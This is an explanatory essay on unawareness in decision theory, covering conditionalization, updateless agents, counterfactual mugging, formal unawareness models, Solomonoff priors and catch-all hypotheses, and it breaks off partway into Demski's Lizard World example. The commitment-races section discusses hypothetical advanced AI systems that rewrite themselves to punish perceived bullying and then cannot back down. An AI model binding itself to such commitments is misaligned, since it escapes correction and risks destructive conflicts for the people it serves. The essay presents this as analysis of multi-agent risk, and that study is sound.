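# Unawareness, growing awareness and open-minded updatelessness

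## What unawareness is and why it troubles agents that commit in advance

In economics and the philosophy of decision-making, unawareness means not having conceived of a possibility. It differs from uncertainty, in which a person has thought of the possibility but doesn't know whether it holds. Almost every real decision involves some unawareness, since nobody thinks of everything. It is a particular problem for an agent that commits to a plan in advance, because the agent can plan only for possibilities it has thought of.

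### Not knowing, and never having thought of it

Under the chess rule *en passant*, when a pawn advances two squares from its starting place and lands beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn may capture it on the next move as if it had advanced only one. Many casual players have never heard of this rule. Such a player has no opinion about it, not even that it is unlikely, and it doesn't affect how she moves her pawns until her opponent captures one this way and explains why. A player who knows the rule but is unsure whether her opponent plays by it can hold the pawn back or ask, whereas the first player doesn't know there is anything to ask about. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), also use a board-game rule discovered midgame as an example of the problem.

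The economist Burkhard Schipper puts the difference as one between lacking information and lacking a conception. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, sets it beside two better-known predicaments. Under risk, a decision-maker can conceive of every relevant contingency and give each a probability. Under ambiguity she can still conceive of them all, but struggles to put numbers on them. Under unawareness some of the contingencies are missing from her picture altogether. (The everyday remark "I was aware of the red light" uses the word in another sense, to mean knowing.)

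Being unaware of a possibility is different from giving it probability zero, and Schipper's earlier paper, *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2011), shows how the difference appears in behaviour. Economists call an event null for someone if changing what she would get in that event makes no difference to her choices. For a chess player who is certain that her opponent does not use *en passant*, "the rule applies" is null, but "the rule does not apply" is not, because she would happily bet on it. For a player who has never heard of the rule, both events are null, and she has no view on either side of the bet.

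What counts as unawareness depends partly on the definition. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, a philosophical introduction to the subject, count an agent as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her decision there and then, without more evidence or reflection. On this definition, the early industrialists were unaware that they might warm the planet, and someone who compares two careers but forgets to consider her health is unaware of how they might affect it. Unawareness does not always lead to a bad choice. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, imported coal seemed to some a viable alternative. Hydropower looks like the right choice today because of its effect on the climate, which nobody considered at the time.

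### Why the usual rule for learning does not help

Bayesian epistemology, the standard theory of degrees of belief, has a rule for changing one's mind. The theory gives a person credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. Her prior is the set of credences she has before taking some piece of evidence into account. In an example adapted from Steele and Stefánsson, a tenant is deciding whether to keep renting her flat or buy one elsewhere. She gives a credence of 0.3 to a steep rise in rent, 0.3 to a small rise and 0.4 to no rise. These credences add up to 1, as they must.

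Then the landlord tells her that the rent will go up. Under conditionalization, her new credence in any proposition B after learning A should be her old credence in B conditional on A, which is P(A and B) divided by P(A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into steps. She assigns zero credence to every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. Her credence in "no rise" goes from 0.4 to 0, and her credence in each of the two kinds of rise goes from 0.3 to 0.5. The two kinds remain equally likely because the evidence did not distinguish between them.

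Now it occurs to her that the owner might sell. She had not previously assigned the sale any probability, not even zero. But she was certain that the flat would remain available at one rent or another, so her credences in those possibilities already add up to one. If she keeps that certainty, she must give the sale probability zero. In general, an agent certain of "X or Y" must give probability zero to any Z that is incompatible with both.

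Once P(Z) is zero, conditionalization cannot raise it. For any evidence E, P(Z and E) cannot be larger than P(Z), so it is also zero, and zero divided by P(E) is still zero. However many "for sale" boards she sees, her credence in Z stays at zero. If the boards are incompatible with everything on her original list, P(E) is zero as well, and the formula requires dividing by zero. Conditionalization redistributes credence among possibilities that a person already has, but it cannot add a new one.

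An agent's awareness state is the set of propositions it can currently entertain, and awareness growth is the enlargement of that set. The sale is a case of expansion, because the tenant adds a possibility that is incompatible with all the old ones. Suppose she then hears talk of the central bank raising interest rates, which would affect her mortgage if she bought. This is a case of refinement, because she splits a possibility already on her list, "Buy, and the rent here goes up", according to whether interest rates rise. Conditionalization does not help with this either, since her old credences do not determine how to divide the 0.6 she gave to a rise in rent between high and low interest rates. Refinement is less disruptive than expansion, though, because it need not upset anything she was certain of, while expansion shows that her old list was incomplete.

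Whether a new thought refines an agent's possibilities or expands them can depend on what she had tacitly assumed. Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who is thinking of releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus, but has not considered that the moth might become a pest itself. This thought refines her possibilities if she had left open how the moth would otherwise behave, and expands them if she had taken for granted that it would do no harm.

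Either way she needs new credences over a larger set of possibilities. This is what Macé and colleagues mean by an agent revising its prior, which they explicitly distinguish from conditionalization. Unawareness also limits what she can plan for. She can decide today how she will respond if the landlord announces a rise, but not how she will respond to a specific possibility she hasn't thought of, since deciding would require thinking of it. At most she can expect, in a general way, that something unforeseen will come up.

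### Choosing by the prior

Most theories of rational choice describe an updateful agent, which conditionalizes on what it has observed and then picks the best act. An updateless agent instead chooses a policy, which is a plan for every situation it might reach. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior and follows it whatever it later observes. Expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

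The usual illustration comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. A being tosses a fair coin. It predicts people's choices perfectly and never lies. On heads, it asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000 ($10,000 in Nesov's version), but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

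An updateful agent keeps its money because it can no longer win the $1,000. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. So the updateless agent pays, even though it knows the coin came up heads. One reader of the post reported a gut reaction of "Hell no!" because paying brings no benefit to the person who pays. Another replied that before the toss anyone should want to be the sort of person who pays, and that being that sort of person means paying when the time comes.

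Another objection in the same discussion shows how unawareness can affect such a plan. A reader imagined a second being that rewards exactly those people who would have refused the first. Suppose it also pays $1,000, and the agent will meet one of the two beings, the second with probability q. Paying is then worth $450 × (1 − q) and refusing is worth $1,000 × q, so paying is the better policy only if q is below 9/29, or about 31%.

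Suppose an updateless agent's prior contained only the first being, so its policy is to pay. Then it thinks of the second being and concludes that it should have given that being a probability of 40% from the start. With that correction, refusing has an expected value of $400 and paying has one of $270. The agent now thinks paying was the worse policy even at time 0, before the toss, which is the point of view from which an updateless agent is supposed to evaluate its policies. An updateful agent would object to paying for a different reason, that the coin has landed and the money is gone. The usual reason for keeping to a plan is that it looked best in advance, but this no longer clearly supports paying, because the agent had overlooked the second being when it made the plan.

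### The pressure to commit early

An agent could avoid much of this by thinking longer before it commits. But Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who interact may be pushed to think less before committing.

The standard example is the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and whoever swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash, which is worse for both than losing. If one driver throws her steering wheel out of the window where the other can see, she has practically won, because he can now only swerve or crash. Something similar holds when two parties divide a pie, or when one threatens the other. Agents who respond sensibly to others' commitments will give way to whoever commits first, so each gains by committing before the rest do. Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race.

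Whether an agent commits "first" depends on how much it has learned about the others when it chooses, more than on clock time. Once it learns that an opponent has bound itself, its best reply is to yield, and it might have done better by committing before it found out. Learning about opponents can therefore hurt even a rational agent. But an agent also benefits from understanding the situation before it does something drastic. Kokotajlo grants this and claims only that the race leads agents to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best, while they still know little.

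Committing in advance can be disastrous if both sides do it, as when both drivers in a game of Chicken throw out their steering wheels. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Their formulas for a fair split differ slightly, so a demand that seems reasonable to one seems like bullying to the other. When they meet years later, neither can back down. Macé and colleagues have a similar worry, that an early AI system might commit itself without ever having conceived of the other side's notions of fairness. In Kokotajlo's account, becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. An agent known to be updateless also has an advantage over updateful opponents, so the race to commit first is a reason to become updateless early, with whatever prior one happens to have.

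These claims rest on argument, not observation, and Kokotajlo called them "vaguely stated and weakly held". One objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. The reply is that people cannot bind themselves the way a program able to alter its own code can. Kokotajlo recalls resolving to be updateless on first hearing of the idea, and later being glad that the resolution was not binding. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the commitment race as a danger of letting AI agents make binding commitments, and adds that the commitments of a few agents could cascade through a network of others. It also notes that the ability to commit, if used carefully, generally makes an agent better off. An agent that refuses ever to commit therefore loses something too, which in the coin game is $450.

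An agent may commit to a policy and then conceive of something that would have changed its commitment. One view is that this should never happen, because a wide enough prior already leaves room for every hypothesis, if only through a catch-all for whatever the agent has not thought of. If it does happen, a closed-minded updateless agent keeps its original policy and ignores the new possibility. An open-minded updateless agent revises its prior and then follows the policy that is best under the revised one. A partly updateless agent would choose which kinds of fact to learn from and stay updateless about the rest.

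## Formal models of unawareness

Comparing these views precisely requires a model of an agent that lacks a concept. Economists' standard model of knowledge needs more than a small change to represent unawareness, although many economists had thought a small change would be enough. Later models differ mainly in which part of the standard model they drop.

### Knowledge on a single set of states

The standard model starts with a set of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. An event is a set of states, so "someone broke in" is the set of states in which someone did. In each state the agent considers certain states possible, and it knows an event if the event holds in all of those. Economists write K(E) for the set of states in which the agent knows E. Because K(E) is itself an event, the agent can also know that it knows E, or know that it doesn't know E.

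Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, illustrate this with Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson. A house has a dog that barks at human intruders and a cat that howls at intruding dogs. There are three possible states: a man broke in, a dog broke in, or neither did. If Watson hears barking, he knows that a man broke in, and if he hears howling, he knows that a dog did. When the night is silent, Holmes concludes that there was no intruder, but Watson misses the significance of the silence and still considers all three states possible.

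That night Watson does not know that a man broke in, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it. He lacks this knowledge in two states, "dog" and "nobody", and he would have learned that he was in one of those two only if he had heard a howl. This looks like unawareness, because a person who is merely uncertain knows what she doesn't know, a property economists call negative introspection. Similarly, when the economist Hart planned his house, he did not foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wanted, and it would be absurd to say that he knew he didn't know about them.

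But the resemblance breaks down. Suppose Watson counts as unaware of an event if he doesn't know it, doesn't know that he doesn't know it, and so on at every level. The only state in which he is unaware of the man is "nobody", so in this model "Watson is unaware of the man" and "nobody broke in" are the same event. By the same definition, Watson is never unaware of that event, so even when he is unaware of the man, he is aware of being unaware of him.

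### The impossibility theorem

Dekel and colleagues show that the trouble is not peculiar to Watson. They write U(E) for the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E. They do not define U in terms of knowledge, and ask only that it meet three conditions:

- Plausibility: an agent that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
- KU introspection: the agent never knows that it is unaware of E. It may know that it is unaware of something, but not of what.
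- AU introspection: an agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

The standard model also assumes necessitation, meaning that the agent always knows the event that contains every state. This event must happen, so necessitation amounts to knowing tautologies such as "it will rain or it won't". Suppose that in some state the agent is unaware of E.

1. By AU introspection, it is unaware of the event U(E).
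2. By plausibility, applied to U(E) instead of E, it does not know that it does not know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, it knows U(E) in no state at all. So "the agent does not know U(E)" holds in every state, which makes it the event that contains every state.
4. From steps 2 and 3, the agent does not know the event that contains every state.
5. By necessitation, it does know that event. This is a contradiction, so the agent is never unaware of anything.

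Dropping necessitation alone does not help, because the standard model also assumes monotonicity, which means that an agent knows every event that follows from an event it knows. The event that contains every state follows from every event, so an agent that does not know that event cannot know any other.

Dekel and colleagues find a three-state example without either assumption, in which the agent is unaware of some events and still knows others. But they object that anyone who is aware of p should at least know that p implies p. In a model built from sets of states, "p implies p" and "q implies q" are the same event, because both hold in every state. An agent that is aware of at least one event therefore knows this event, but by step 4 an agent that is unaware of at least one event does not. So the agent is either aware of everything, or unaware of everything and knows nothing.

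They trace the result to two assumptions taken together. "Real states" is the assumption that every proposition is either true or false in every state. "Event sufficiency" is the assumption that whether the agent knows or is aware of a proposition depends only on the set of states in which it is true. The best-known later models each give up one of these assumptions. Rathke (2023) instead keeps the single set of states and revises necessitation in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, arguing that an unaware agent violates it anyway. Any such revision that keeps the three conditions must also block the argument from "p implies p". *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) uses states that leave some matters open, and avoids the theorem by slightly weakening one of its axioms.

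### Awareness as a list of sentences

Fagin and Halpern had already developed a logic that gives up event sufficiency in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985; full version 1988). They started from the idea that one must be aware of a concept before one can have beliefs about it. In their logic, each state comes with a list of the sentences the agent is aware of there. The agent implicitly knows a sentence if it is true in all the states the agent considers possible, and explicitly knows it if it is also on the list.

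Schipper's (2014) handbook chapter *Awareness* illustrates this with the sale of a firm whose shares are worth $100 each. The owner has thought of a lawsuit that would lower the value of each share by $20, and the buyer has not. The buyer has thought of an innovation that would raise it by $20, and the owner has not. The lawsuit and the innovation may each happen or not, which gives four states, and neither party can rule any of them out. The owner's list contains only sentences about the lawsuit, and the buyer's contains only sentences about the innovation. "There will be a lawsuit or there won't" and "there will be an innovation or there won't" are both true in all four states, but the owner explicitly knows only the first.

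The lists can contain any sentences, so an agent could be aware of "A and B" but not of "B and A". This might describe someone who reads only the top of a page of search results. To represent a missing concept, modellers usually require that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every basic proposition in it. This sets aside the separate problem of agents failing to work out the consequences of what they know.

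Schipper finds implicit knowledge hard to make sense of here. The owner is unaware of the innovation in all four states, so he implicitly knows that he is unaware of it. This is like Newton saying that he knew the theory of relativity but was unaware of it. Some authors reply that implicit knowledge is what the agent would know if it became aware, but becoming aware might change what it knows. The model also describes the situation only from outside, since showing it to the buyer would reveal the lawsuit to him.

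### Spaces of differing richness

In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) build the agent's limited vocabulary into the states themselves. They replace the single set of states with several state spaces, some richer than others. A projection maps each richer space to each poorer one, erasing whatever the poorer one cannot express.

The simplest case has two spaces, as in an example from *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025). The poor space describes only p, so it has two states, "p" and "not p". The rich space also describes q and has four states, "both", "p only", "q only" and "neither". A diagram would show the four rich states in a row above the two poor ones, with lines running down from "both" and "p only" to "p", and from "q only" and "neither" to "not p".

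The event p now covers the poor state "p" and the two rich states above it. The event q covers "both" and "q only", and its negation covers "p only" and "neither". In the poor space q is neither true nor false, so this model gives up real states. Dekel and colleagues had suggested the same remedy. They pointed out that a state in the standard model has to describe both the world as it is and the world as the agent sees it, and that an unaware agent's picture should be less complete.

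Suppose the true state is "both", but in every rich state the agent considers possible only the two poor states. The agent is then uncertain about p and unaware of q. All three conditions on unawareness hold, and so does necessitation, because the agent still knows every tautology in its own vocabulary. The proof of the theorem fails at step 3. "The agent does not know that it is unaware of q" is true throughout the rich space, but because it is about q, it has no truth value in the poor space. It is therefore no longer the event that contains every state, so the agent can fail to know it without contradiction.

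The approach also models what people think about each other's awareness. The sale of the firm has four spaces, one describing both the lawsuit and the innovation, one only the lawsuit, one only the innovation, and one neither. The owner reasons in the space that describes only the lawsuit. He takes the buyer to be reasoning in the one that describes neither, so he knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit. Li (2008) builds a similar structure from the yes-or-no questions that an agent has in mind. As Schipper's handbook chapter explains, the multiple-space model can express exactly what Fagin and Halpern's logic can when awareness depends only on basic propositions. The choice between them is then mostly a matter of convenience and interpretation.

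### Games in which players discover moves

In *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (2012; journal version 2013), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper apply the same idea to games that unfold over time. An ordinary game tree shows every sequence of moves, and a player's information set contains the points in the tree that she considers possible when she moves. The paper's generalized extensive-form games have several trees, some with branches missing. If a player at a point in the full tree has not thought of certain moves, her information set lies in a smaller tree that lacks them. Her history in the game therefore determines both what she has observed and what she has conceived of. If she forgets nothing, her awareness can grow but not shrink as play goes on.

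Cutting the unknown moves out of the full tree, as though they were unavailable, isn't enough to model unawareness. Suppose Anna prefers Bach and Ben prefers Stravinsky, but each would rather go with the other than alone. Ben would like Mozart best of all, but that concert is in a distant town and he needs Anna's car to get there. If she keeps the car, he can infer that she plans to hear Bach, because lending it would have brought her a payoff of 2 and she must be hoping for the 3 she gets when they both hear Bach. He therefore goes to Bach as well. Now suppose the Mozart concert is in town, Ben has never heard of it, and Anna doesn't mention it. He can't wonder why she kept quiet, so he learns nothing about her intentions, and either of the two concerts he knows about remains a reasonable choice.

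In an ordinary game, a strategy is a plan that the player could write down before play begins. In a game with unawareness, it is the modeller's list of what she would do at every information set, including those in trees she has not yet conceived of. Heifetz and colleagues conclude that such a strategy is not a plan made in advance. An updateless agent can therefore choose at time 0 only the part of its policy that belongs to the tree it then has in mind.

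Heifetz and colleagues say that joining the trees with an opening move in which chance picks one of them would not restore a single plan. The player would begin by giving one tree probability 1 and might later switch to another, even though nothing in the play had contradicted her earlier view. Updating by Bayes' rule cannot produce such a switch, whatever the initial probabilities.

They also describe a case in which unawareness and probability zero lead to different choices. A decision-maker must pick one of two policies, each right for one of two conditions of the world. An expert who shares his interests sees which condition holds and recommends a policy. A false recommendation would be ten times as bad for her as a wrong choice. The decision-maker has thought of only one condition, and the expert recommends the policy that suits the other. He sees no reason for this, so he concludes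 that she has acted irrationally and ignores her. If he had thought of the other condition and given it probability zero, he would have concluded that it held after all and followed her advice. This difference depends on his looking for a rational explanation for her advice. An unaware person might also invent a wrong explanation, such as that her interests conflict with his.

### Telling unawareness from probability zero

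In most of these models the modeller stipulates what the agent is aware of. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, does the same and contrasts this with inferring awareness from choices. Schipper (2012), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, does infer awareness from choices, partly in answer to a referee who asked whether unawareness differed from assigning probability zero. He proves that the difference between the two chess players holds in general for expected-utility maximizers in the multiple-space model: a person is unaware of an event if and only if her choices treat both the event and its complement as null.

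His example is a buyer who must choose between contracts for a firm that might face a lawsuit. One contract makes the buyer pay for the lawsuit, another makes the seller pay, and a third makes the seller pay but requires the buyer to pay him a fee if no lawsuit occurs. A buyer who gives the lawsuit probability zero doesn't care who would pay for it, but she objects to the fee because she is certain she would owe it. A buyer who is certain of the lawsuit doesn't mind the fee, but does care who pays for the lawsuit. Only someone who hasn't thought of the lawsuit is indifferent between all three contracts, since nobody can give probability zero to both an event and its complement.

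The test is hard to carry out, because offering someone a bet on a lawsuit tells her that there might be one. Schipper's example avoids this problem because the buyer may overlook a clause in a long legal document. He also shows that a modeller can reproduce an unaware person's choices with probability zero, but only by assigning it to sets of states that need not be events.

### Knowing that something is missing

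People often suspect that there is something they haven't thought of, and KU introspection allows this as long as they don't know what it is. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø 2014; journal version 2017) represents the suspicion by adding a consequence x, "none of the above", to the ones a person can describe. Suppose she is choosing between two drugs, each of which may succeed, fail, or have an effect that nobody has foreseen. Three possible results for each drug give nine states, four of which she can describe completely. The other five include x.

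Karni and Vierø let her have preferences only over bets that someone could settle. A bet that pays x in a fully described state is meaningless, because that state contains no new consequence. But she can accept a bet that pays x in one of the other five states, because she will have discovered the new consequence if that state occurs. Their theory derives from her choices a probability that she will encounter something unknown and a utility for it, which is high if the unknown excites her and low if it frightens her. A discovery can lower or raise that probability. Explorers who charted a new region left fewer regions to find, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had been able to ask. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø 2021) extends the approach to decisions with long time horizons.

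A catch-all of this kind also fits the model with several spaces. In a 2025 paper, Schipper describes someone who has drawn red and blue balls from an urn and allows for a "new colour". When she draws a green ball, the richer space has separate states for "green" and "another new colour", and both project to the old "new colour". The same idea has proved harder to express in logic. Schipper reports that an early system by Halpern and Rêgo could not represent an agent that was unsure whether it was aware of everything, and that they had to revise the system to allow for this.

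In games, Heifetz and colleagues use placeholder moves, which they take from Halpern and Rêgo. In their example, a doctoral student has thought of two topics for his dissertation, and his professor can point him to a book. The student expects to find "something" in it and to benefit, so he has a reason to read it. When he does, he discovers two more topics, one far better than anything he had considered and the other worse.

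## The view that a wide enough prior leaves nothing to discover

An agent that began with some probability for every possible hypothesis would have nothing left to become aware of and would learn by conditionalization alone. If it were updateless, it could choose its policy at time 0 without worrying that it had overlooked a hypothesis. On this view, handling unawareness requires a wider prior but no new decision theory, and an agent that has to revise its prior started with a bad one.

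One way to get a prior this wide is to represent hypotheses as computer programs and include every program. A more modest way is to group everything the agent hasn't thought of into a single hypothesis and give it a probability.

### Every hypothesis a computer can express

The tenant who had not thought of a sale got stuck because she gave it probability zero, which no evidence could raise. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues for avoiding this by giving every possible hypothesis, however unlikely, a starting probability above zero. The hard part is listing the possible hypotheses, and in 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to do it.

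Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, sets out the construction. Treat everything the agent will ever observe as a sequence of symbols, x. A hypothesis h is a rule, which a computer could follow, that gives each sequence a probability h(x). Its complexity K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it on some fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. Its prior weight is 2^(−K(h)), so a 10-bit hypothesis gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one gets about a millionth. Solomonoff's mixture M is the weighted sum of all of them:

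M(x) = the sum, over every h, of 2^(−K(h)) × h(x).

This weighting favours simple hypotheses without excluding complicated ones. Because no term in the sum is negative, M(x) is at least 2^(−K(h)) × h(x) for every hypothesis h and every sequence x. Mathematicians call this property dominance.

Suppose the true hypothesis is deterministic and takes 100 bits. It gives probability 1 to what actually happens, so the mixture gives the agent's whole history a probability of at least 2^(−100), however long that history gets. The mixture's probability for a history is the product of its predictions at each step, so if those predictions kept going badly wrong, the product would fall below 2^(−100). The probabilities that the agent gives at each step to something other than what comes next add up, over all time, to at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69. A similar bound holds when the true hypothesis involves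 chance.

The more striking claim for unawareness is that the list already contains every hypothesis, "including yet unknown or unnamed ones", so in theory nobody ever needs to add one. Hutter applies this to the well-known puzzle of what prior a Bayesian should give a theory that turns up after the evidence for it. For example, astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. On Hutter's account, the length of a theory's program fixes its prior, regardless of when anyone thought of it. A theory rigged to fit the data has to contain the data, so its program is longer and its prior lower. If this worked in practice, the agent in the coin game could calculate the prior for the second being instead of wondering whether 40% was right.

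### What the mixture leaves out

The mixture M is uncomputable. Hutter accepts this and treats M as a "gold standard" for practitioners to approximate, for instance with data compressors. But *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that no computable approximation behaves like M in the long run.

A construction that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows why. Given any computable method for predicting a string of 0s and 1s, we can build a string by writing down, at each step, the symbol to which the method assigns the lower probability. The method then never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half, however long it runs. The string is computable because the method is, so every computable predictor fails in some computable world, while Solomonoff's mixture succeeds in all of them. Putnam directed his argument at Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. *Solomonoff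 induction* (2026) generalizes it and concludes that no prior is truly universal.

The same construction works against the mixture itself. A string whose next symbol is always the one to which M assigns the lower probability cannot be on the list of hypotheses. If it were, M would eventually predict each next symbol with near certainty, which contradicts the way the string is defined. Its weight is therefore zero, and conditionalization can't raise it. An opponent who can always anticipate the agent's predictions and act against them would produce such a string. More generally, a world that contains the agent contains the agent's reasoning, and if that reasoning really uses M, no program can reproduce it in full. The being in the coin game, which predicts everyone perfectly, might fall outside the list for this reason. A computable agent does fit inside a computable world, but Putnam's original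 construction applies to it.

Hutter has a partial answer. Finding a physical system that no computer could simulate would overturn a widely held thesis about computation. Even in such a world, M predicts nearly as well in the long run as any computable method. For example, it can learn the bias of a coin when that bias is an uncomputable number. This is a good defence of M as a predictor, but a weaker defence of the claim that nothing is left to discover, because an agent can predict as well as any computer could and still not have the truth among its hypotheses.

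An agent can also have a hypothesis in its prior without being able to plan around it. The mixture includes a program for chess with *en passant*, but to benefit from it, the casual player would have to run that program, notice where it differs from the chess she knows, and work out what to do with her pawns. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power does all this when it calculates the expected utility of each policy, so it can plan around every hypothesis it has. For anyone else, having a hypothesis without being able to plan around it is still unawareness, at least on Steele and Stefánsson's definition, which counts an agent as aware only of what it could factor into its decision at the time.

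Demski's (2024) forum post on updateless decision theory, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, raises a related problem. An agent that plans in detail for everything it might later believe must contain all its possible later states of mind in its present one, and those later states may be just as large or larger.

In his master's thesis in logic, *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, Romanovskiy (2022) grants the appeal of giving every possible proposition a credence from the start, so that the rest of inquiry is just observing and conditionalizing. But he argues that such a theory could not guide anyone's actions, because the number of propositions would paralyse them. He also argues that it would be unfair to blame people for falling short of the theory, since it would require today's scientists to know the content of future theories. He cites Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory,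 who called it "utterly ridiculous" to plan one's life by envisaging every conceivable policy. Savage recommended confining attention to a "small world", such as whether it will rain and whether to take an umbrella.

The choice of universal machine is also a problem, and a bigger one for an updateless agent than for an ordinary one. If switching machines lengthens one hypothesis's program by 30 bits and leaves another's unchanged, their relative weight changes by a factor of about a billion. For a predictor, enough data will outweigh this difference. Hutter admits that predictions from short sequences can be arbitrary, and suggests giving the predictor all of science first. But an updateless agent ranks its policies using the hypotheses' prior weights, as if it had seen no data. If it includes science in its prior, it has updated on science, and there needs to be a reason why it should do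 that but not update on the coin.

### None of the above

The catch-all requires much less of the agent. The tenant could have reserved a credence of 0.1 for "something else happens to the flat". When the sale occurred to her, she could have assigned it perhaps 0.06 of that and kept 0.04 for whatever else she had missed. Every expansion of her awareness would then be a refinement.

Abner Shimony brought the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed rivals is true, into Bayesian philosophy of science in 1970. In his version, scientists do not try to assign it a probability, and they calculate probabilities only within the bounds of a particular investigation. Most later writers have shared his caution. The philosopher John Earman also objected to taking each new theory's credence from the catch-all. If the catch-all starts at 0.1 and each new theory gets half of what remains, the tenth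 gets about 0.0001. This method also leaves the old theories' credences unchanged, whereas the rival theories of Lorentz and Abraham lost credence when special relativity was introduced.

The most common complaint is that there is no principled way to choose the catch-all's prior, because the catch-all is only the claim that the known hypotheses are false. Another problem is its likelihoods, which are how probable each piece of evidence would be if the catch-all were true. Sometimes these are clear. If the only hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant, the catch-all is that she isn't, and the likelihood of a positive test is the test's false positive rate. But if the hypothesis is the Standard Model of particle physics and the evidence is a rare particle decay, the catch-all covers every theory that nobody has yet formulated, and nobody can say how probable those theories make the decay. Romanovskiy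 objects to borrowing the average likelihood from the known theories, because new theories often depart sharply from that average, as special relativity did by making it certain that light has the same speed for all observers in uniform motion.

Without a likelihood for the catch-all, one cannot calculate the new credence in any hypothesis, because that requires dividing by the total probability of the evidence, to which the catch-all contributes. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) therefore leave the catch-all's prior and likelihood undefined and compare only the hypotheses that someone has stated. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella, and all five are positive. Each dish has a 20% chance of testing positive if the restaurant breaks the hygiene rules and a 1% chance if it keeps them. If she initially thought the two equally likely, a breach is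 now 3.2 million times as probable as compliance. Then it occurs to her that her testing kit may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. If she gives contamination the same prior as a breach, it is now 3,125 times as probable as a breach. These ratios don't give her absolute probabilities, so a hypothesis that is millions of times as probable as the stated alternatives may still be improbable.

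### Awareness as discernment

These difficulties have led many philosophers to say that orthodox Bayesianism cannot handle awareness growth. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that they have misunderstood what a catch-all is, since one can know a good deal about a proposition without being able to spell out its content. She imagines someone who has never heard of short stories receiving a wrapped book and wondering whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. Critics say that this person can't assign a probability to "something else" without knowing what it would be. But if the book came from a friend who loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think it is something else. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed can be confident that the right one is still to come.

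Ordinary propositions are not always easier to assess either. A person with no training in physics who hears of two candidate theories understands neither any better than "some other theory". Scientists often understand two theories well and still have no idea which one the evidence favours. De Canson argues that excluding propositions that are hard to assess would exclude most of what Bayesians study.

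De Canson also denies that the catch-all is a device for absorbing future surprises. In orthodox Bayesianism, as she defines it, the top proposition in the agent's set must be necessarily true, and "it is a novel or a book of poems" is not. The theory also requires an agent who can entertain a proposition to be able to entertain its negation. So the recipient's propositions already included "neither a novel nor poems", which is an ordinary negation like "it will not rain". When the recipient learns of short stories, she splits "something else" into "stories" and "something else still", just as she might split "poems" into prose and verse. De Canson concludes that all awareness growth is a gain in the ability to distinguish possibilities.

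Someone might be convinced that all books are novels or poems. De Canson treats this as a failure of logical omniscience, a problem Bayesians have anyway.

Romanovskiy, replying to earlier work by de Canson, holds that the catch-all is optional. In his example, Liudmila is guessing where her partner will take her for dinner. She has thought of Indonesian, Surinamese and Italian restaurants, but not of the Mexican one. One argument for including "somewhere else" is that she would otherwise have to bet everything she owns that the restaurant is one of those three. Romanovskiy replies that offering her this bet would make her think of "somewhere else", and she could then refuse. De Canson's own argument was that nobody should be certain of something that only observation can settle. Romanovskiy answers that Liudmila's credence of 1 is an assumption she makes for the evening and can drop. The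 2024 paper does not remove this disagreement, because it assumes that a credence of 1 means absolute certainty and that the top proposition is necessarily true. If credences belong to a particular inquiry, as Romanovskiy thinks, the argument for always including a catch-all fails.

De Canson may well be right about how to represent awareness growth, but an updateless agent also has to choose a policy. Suppose that in the coin game it sets aside 40% for a catch-all, "some arrangement I haven't thought of". It has no way to tell whether paying or refusing would earn more under that arrangement, so it treats them as equal there, and paying comes out ahead by 0.6 × $450 = $270. Then it thinks of the second being, which rewards those who would refuse the first, and decides that this being deserved the whole 40%. At that probability, as before, refusing is the better policy. The agent had reserved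 the right probability and still chose what it now considers the worse policy. It could have added a clause to its policy saying what to do if a new possibility emerged from the catch-all, but the dispute is over whether that clause should tell it to reconsider or to carry on.

### Lizard World

A universal prior may include too much detail, the opposite of the worry about the catch-all. Demski imagines an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance that it will end up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward any agent whose policy is to behave that way everywhere else. The agent then finds itself on Earth, facing the coin game.

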